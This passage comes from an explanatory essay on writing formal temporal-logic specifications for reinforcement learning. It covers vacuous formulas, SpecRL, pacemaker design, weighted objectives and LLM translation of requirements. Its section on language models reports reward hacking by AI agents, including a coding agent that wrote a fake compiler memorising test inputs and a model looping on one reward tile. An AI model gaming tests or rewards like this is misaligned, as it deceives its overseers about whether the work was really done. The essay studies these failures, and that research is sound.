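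Komp found several errors. A surgeon could satisfy the formula without using the forceps, which hold the eye steady. The G at the front made the sequence start again whenever the forceps or knife appeared, and the formula could not represent two tools in use for the same stretch of time. A repair program then compared variants of the formula with the records and changed the G to an X and the "or" to an "and". The repaired formula restricts the operation only if the surgeon is using both the forceps and the knife at the second step, so an operation with no tools would satisfy it.

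Komp calls the results "mixed but promising" and notes that the program cannot put back a tool the model left out. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) advises accurate human supervision when language models translate requirements.

### Formulas that demand nothing

The repaired surgery formula has a common fault, known as vacuous satisfaction. A simpler example is

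G(alarm → F response)

which requires a response to every alarm. If no alarm ever sounds, the run satisfies the formula and nobody has to respond to anything. The heart-rate formula above has a similar weakness, since any run shorter than a minute satisfies it.

A vacuous result is merely uninformative in ordinary verification, but in RL it can become the agent's goal. If the agent can switch off the alarm, doing so satisfies the specification with probability 1 and earns the full reward under a faithful translation of the specification into rewards. The designer would have to add a requirement that the alarm stays on.

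The same problem arises when a machine learns to write the specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks that a program meets its specification, but every program meets "ensures true", which places no requirement on the output. The reward therefore also depended on tests of whether the specification rejected wrong outputs, such as 100 for the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

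A model could earn 0.05 for producing usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiled, another 0.30 if it passed the verifier and up to a further 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. Under these rewards alone, the trivial specification "ensures true" would have earned 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would have earned 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore gave trivial specifications a reward of zero. They describe this as a precaution and do not report any model exploiting the loophole.

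They did observe a different failure when they removed the reward for passing the verifier. The model's specifications then rejected 29 per cent of the wrong outputs, compared with 22 per cent under the full reward, but fewer of the specifications passed the verifier than before RL training. A specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting correct ones as well, and the tests did not penalise this.

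SpecRL could generate its tests automatically because it had a working program to compare each specification with. An engineer who wants to train an RL agent has no such program, since the correct behaviour is what the agent is supposed to find. People would have to supply the examples of unwanted behaviour.

### Checking a specification

Some checks need no human judgement. The algorithm in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* determines whether anything can satisfy a set of requirements, so it would catch a lower heart-rate limit set above the upper limit. A vacuity check can test whether the condition in an "if … then" requirement ever becomes true, and could reveal, for example, that no alarm ever sounds. Neither check detects a formula that imposes a real constraint, but the wrong one. The heart-rate formula that allows a 30-second pause would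 pass both, as long as the runs last longer than a minute.

Simulation would reveal the pause only if the simulated heart stopped for that long. Komp describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It had passed standard testing, but the testers had not foreseen that an experienced operator could change the dose settings too quickly for the software to register.

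Software can also generate example traces from a formula for its author to compare with what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes such a tool, STL Debugger, which its authors found useful despite their backgrounds in logic. But a few examples that look right can reinforce the habit, seen in the capture-the-flag study, of stopping at the first plan that works. Greenman and colleagues suggest that their participants might have made fewer errors if the survey had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The formula's author still has to recognise when it accepts a trace they meant to exclude.

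Judging whether a learned behaviour is an error may require an expert in the application. In the 2024 pacemaker study, a pacemaker designer inspected the controller that the agents had learned. In two places it paced one chamber even though it had just sensed a natural beat in the other, which may look like an error. Komp and colleagues explain that this is acceptable because a pacemaker has to pace when the waiting time runs out, whatever the heart is doing. A reviewer who knew only the logic might not have been able to judge this. The inspection was practical because the whole controller fitted into one diagram, with a single valid action in each state. A large neural network that drives a car has no such diagram, so an expert would have to judge it from a sample of its behaviour.

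## Human values and open-ended tasks

The specifications so far concern grid cells, electrical pulses and the order of events. People also care about things that are harder to reduce to true-or-false facts, such as how a patient feels. *Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Komp, Boggaram and colleagues, 2025), a medical review that Trivedi co-wrote, gives the example of a pacemaker that learns its own settings and should avoid making the patient lightheaded.

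### Lightheadedness

A pacemaker has sensors for electrical activity, movement and breathing, but none for lightheadedness. An engineer must decide which signals should count as lightheadedness, and the review gives three possibilities. The device may be pacing the atria too slowly, the ventricles may not be reaching the desired rate, or the heart rate may drop suddenly when it hits the upper limit. Each possibility leads to a different formula, and a device that satisfies one formula could still leave the patient lightheaded for another reason.

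Even the right reading would not be enough, because an agent could prevent lightheadedness by pacing so fast that it causes chest pain. The engineer could limit the pacing rate, but the right limit may depend on the patient. In the myPACE trial, people with one type of heart failure had a better quality of life with a faster programmed heart rate. In the RAPID-HF trial, faster pacing during exercise did not improve oxygen consumption. According to the review, one explanation is that some patients do better at higher rates and others at lower ones.

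The review concludes that reward translation "requires constant evaluation and refinement". This is a more modest claim than the argument that an engineer should write the formula and leave the reward to a proven procedure. The procedure can't detect that avoiding lightheadedness has led to chest pain, so a patient or doctor has to notice and someone has to change the formula.

### Degrees and trade-offs

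A run either satisfies a formula or does not, which makes mild preferences awkward to express. In the reward-machine paper, Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that must bring mail and coffee to an office. Either order is acceptable, but the robot should preferably get the mail first so that the coffee doesn't go cold. Requiring this order in the formula would make the other order a complete failure, but if the formula allowed both, the robot would have no reason to prefer one. They therefore make delivery a formal requirement and express the preference as a reward.

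*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* shows how the two work together, using the example of a robot that travels between a clean and a dirty laboratory. The robot earns a reward each time it reaches the dirty laboratory from the clean one, but it has to pay for decontamination between visits. Two decontamination stations charge different fees, both smaller than the reward, and the cheaper station is off the shortest route. One door of the clean laboratory is a short cut, but a "zapper" guards it. The robot has to disable the zapper the first time it goes through, and if it fails, it can never complete its task.

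A robot guided only by rewards will gamble on the zapper if the risk is low enough, and that threshold can be surprisingly high. If the short cut reduced a round trip from 20 steps to 10 and each trip earned the same net reward at its end, a robot with γ = 0.99 would accept a failure risk of up to 52 per cent.

With the formal requirement and the fees but no reward for visits, the robot delays, because the requirement sets no deadline and discounting makes a later fee count for less. At γ = 0.99, putting off a fee by 1,000 steps makes it almost negligible. No policy is best, since waiting longer always saves a little more.

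Hahn and colleagues combine the two by treating the formal requirements as promises. If the robot breaks a promise, it receives the worst possible payoff, whatever rewards it has collected. This rules out the zapper. The reward for visits makes each trip profitable, so discounting now favours going soon. RL found a suitable policy in 20 minutes on a laptop processor. But if the designer set the reward below the cheaper fee, every trip would lose money and the robot would procrastinate again.

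### Weights, rankings and thresholds

A designer's formal requirements may also conflict. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer give each requirement a weight, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities. In one example, an agent decides how many times to flip a pair of biased coins, up to four. The requirements are that the first coin, which has a 1/12 probability of heads, never lands heads and that the second, which has a 1/4 probability, lands heads at least once.

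With equal weights, four flips are best, satisfying the "never heads" requirement with probability 0.71 and the other with probability 0.68. With a weight of 0.7 on "never heads" and 0.3 on the other, two flips are best, and the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.44. Raising the weight on "never heads" only slightly changes the best choice again, to one flip at 0.72 and no flips at 0.76, where the other requirement is never satisfied.

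The designer can instead rank the formulas. The agent then maximises the probability of the top-ranked formula and uses the next one only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a grid of 4 by 7 cells. A robot should patrol one of two pairs of cells forever, stay out of dangerous cells, and reach a charging station at some point. It moves one or two cells at a time, with equal probability where there is room, so it can land in danger by accident. The ranking determines how often it meets each requirement:

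| Ranking | Patrols | Avoids danger | Recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, then safety, then charging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Safety, then patrol, then charging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol, then safety and charging equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ranking safety strictly above usefulness has extreme consequences when no policy is perfectly safe. An agent with this ranking would give up all its useful work to reduce the risk of an accident from one in a million to one in two million.

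Thresholds are a less extreme option. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies agents that maximise the probability of one objective while keeping the probability of another at or above a set level. For example, a robot could maximise its chance of servicing a group of locations forever while ensuring a probability of at least 0.95 that it keeps returning to its charging station.

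A threshold can produce odd behaviour too. In one of their examples, an agent can stay safely where it is or leave, with equal chances of reaching its goal or a forbidden state. If it must avoid the forbidden state with a probability of at least 0.9, the best policy is to stay forever with probability 0.8 and leave with probability 0.2. A designer who asked for 90 per cent safety may not have wanted the agent to take a 50 per cent risk of entering the forbidden state in one run out of five.

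Designers can therefore still misspecify the objective with all three methods. The methods do make the designer's choice easier to understand, since a weight on a satisfaction probability doesn't depend on the discount factor or on how quickly the agent succeeds. Booth's participants went wrong mainly because they overlooked how rewards add up over time, and that mistake cannot occur with these methods. But Hahn and colleagues leave the weights and rankings to a "decision maker", and for a pacemaker, the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer might all choose differently.

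Letting people choose between outcomes instead of weights may help. Hahn and colleagues trained blackjack agents with 15 weightings of winning and not losing, which took about 25 seconds each, and plotted the resulting probabilities. A decision maker could pick a point on that curve. This is practical for two objectives, but the number of combinations to train and compare grows quickly as the designer adds objectives.

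### Labels and state spaces

Every label in a formula needs a detector. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labeling function as a set of event detectors, and *Do It for HER* (2026) points out that earlier logic-based methods treat this function as a black box. On a grid, the detector only looks up the agent's cell. Detecting exercise with a pacemaker is harder, because its movement sensor also reacts to other vibrations. According to the medical review, most commercial devices therefore check movement against breathing.

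Detection errors can be dangerous even if the device follows its rules. In pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, the device mistakes another electrical signal for a natural atrial beat and paces the heart too fast. The faithfulness theorem does not rule out such errors because it takes the labels as given, so an agent that learns to fool a detector can earn the full reward.

The formula itself can also cause difficulty. Hahn and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for promises written in LTL is 2EXPTIME-hard. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as in 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Typical formulas are much easier. The team generated 10,000 random formulas with four labels, and its software processed 99.5 per cent of them within a ten-minute limit, producing automata with an average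 of seven states. One automaton grew from 14 states to 25 million before the software shrank it to 60. A pacemaker specification was more demanding, and the group had to keep its automata separate.

The product of environment and automata grows as well. In one benchmark from the multi-objective paper, an agent tries to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which is impossible, so it aims for as many as it can. The environment has 19 states, but each of the seven formulas multiplies the size of the product by six, giving 5.3 million states. Learning still took less than four seconds, because the tool builds only the parts that the agent visits. The slowest benchmark was a computer-virus problem in which the agent had to discover a long sequence of actions. It took 192 seconds, though its product had only 58,248 states.

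However, these problems are small. The largest environment in the set has 41,472 states, while there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. A method that stores a value for every state therefore cannot learn from camera images.

### Larger tasks

Deep RL replaces the table of values with a neural network. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) trained agents on LTL tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot and groups of drones. Such agents may never find a rewarded behaviour by chance, so the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the next subgoal. If Φ measures closeness, the extra reward for a step is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). Over a whole run these terms cancel out, except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so they don't change which policy is best. In the hardest environment, success rates rose from near zero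 to between 75 and 97 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but it falls well short of what a medical device needs. Someone also has to write the measures of closeness, and the method assumes that the labelling function is correct.

Breaking a task into subtasks helps with the same problem. In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Shah (2026) rewards an agent for progress along a path through the automaton. An agent that must keep visiting three regions while avoiding a fourth can therefore learn from reaching the first region, even if it has never completed the circuit. Shah also divides tasks among teams of agents, but warns that full formal guarantees for learned robot behaviour may never be possible because the real world is so complex.

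Language models could do some of the work of writing formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system whose formulas were well formed in 94 per cent of cases but had the intended meaning in only 28 per cent. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each given five examples, got the meaning right in 13 to 15 per cent of cases. These three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

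The errors were also hard to catch automatically. About 86 per cent of the system's formulas were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least 58 per cent of all its output passed these three checks but had the wrong meaning. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that accuracy falls as formulas get larger and more deeply nested.

Labels again cause much of the difficulty. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time in a test. When the labels also had to refer to the right things in each setting, its accuracy dropped to 74 per cent for traffic lights, 59 per cent for search and rescue, and 39 per cent for a warehouse.

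### Reward hacking by language models

Trivedi's work concerns controllers for particular systems, and he has not claimed that his argument applies to current language models. The models are still a useful test of it, because developers often train and judge them by criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. Across runs, the 90th-percentile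 gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because an honest program with bugs would also fail hidden tests. The fake compiler, though, is a clear case of reward hacking. A formal specification that covered every possible input would have ruled it out, because no finite table can cover them all. But somebody would first have to formalise what a compiler should do, and a model rewarded for writing specifications may have an incentive to write trivial ones, as SpecRL's designers recognised.

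Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a grid version of the boat race, in which the agent earns rewards for stepping on arrow tiles around a circuit. The prompt did not mention the goal of completing laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop, stepping on and off a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on a hidden measure of progress round the track, and 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps. The reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction. Stating the goal therefore helped the Instruct model, but did not raise its score to that of the reasoning version. A formula that required the agent to visit every arrow tile repeatedly would have ruled out GPT-5-mini's loop.

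A formula would be less useful in the tomato-watering task, where a special tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points for tomatoes that appeared watered, but only 3.4 on the hidden measure of how many really were. "Always watered" is easy to write as a formula, but a detector that relied on the same observations would also mistake dry tomatoes for watered ones.

Some newer models exploit such loopholes less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) cautions that the behaviour may be moving to harder tasks instead of disappearing. It also found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on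 unambiguous ones, which supports Trivedi's case for exact requirements. However, the agents sometimes cheated on the unambiguous problems too.

Mathematics suits formal specification better than almost any other field. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof against a formal statement, which is often only a few lines long. The statement captures most of what people want, apart from qualities such as clarity and insight. Checking a proof requires no sensors, and a proof is either valid or not. An AI system can't succeed by memorising examples if the statement covers infinitely many cases.

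The formal statement still has to match the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out "greater than 2", a system can refute it immediately, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The proof assistant will accept the refutation, although it has no bearing on the actual conjecture.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

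*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal assurance to AI systems in general. Its approach combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, with a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Trivedi is not among the paper's 17 authors, but Mungojerrie has the same parts on a small scale: an MDP, a formula and a model checker.

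In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees about complex AI systems. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, later defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Supporters point out that the proposal calls for quantitative guarantees, which could be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that nothing will go wrong. Such a limit would still depend on the accuracy of the model.

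Even with an accurate model, engineers would still have to decide what to specify. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. This is the lightheadedness problem on a larger scale, since an engineer would need a manipulation detector that a capable system could not fool. Another commenter calls the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", while a more sympathetic reader sees software security as the part most worth saving. In software security, the program's code supplies much of the model, and a requirement such as "no user can read another user's private files" is comparatively easy to state exactly.
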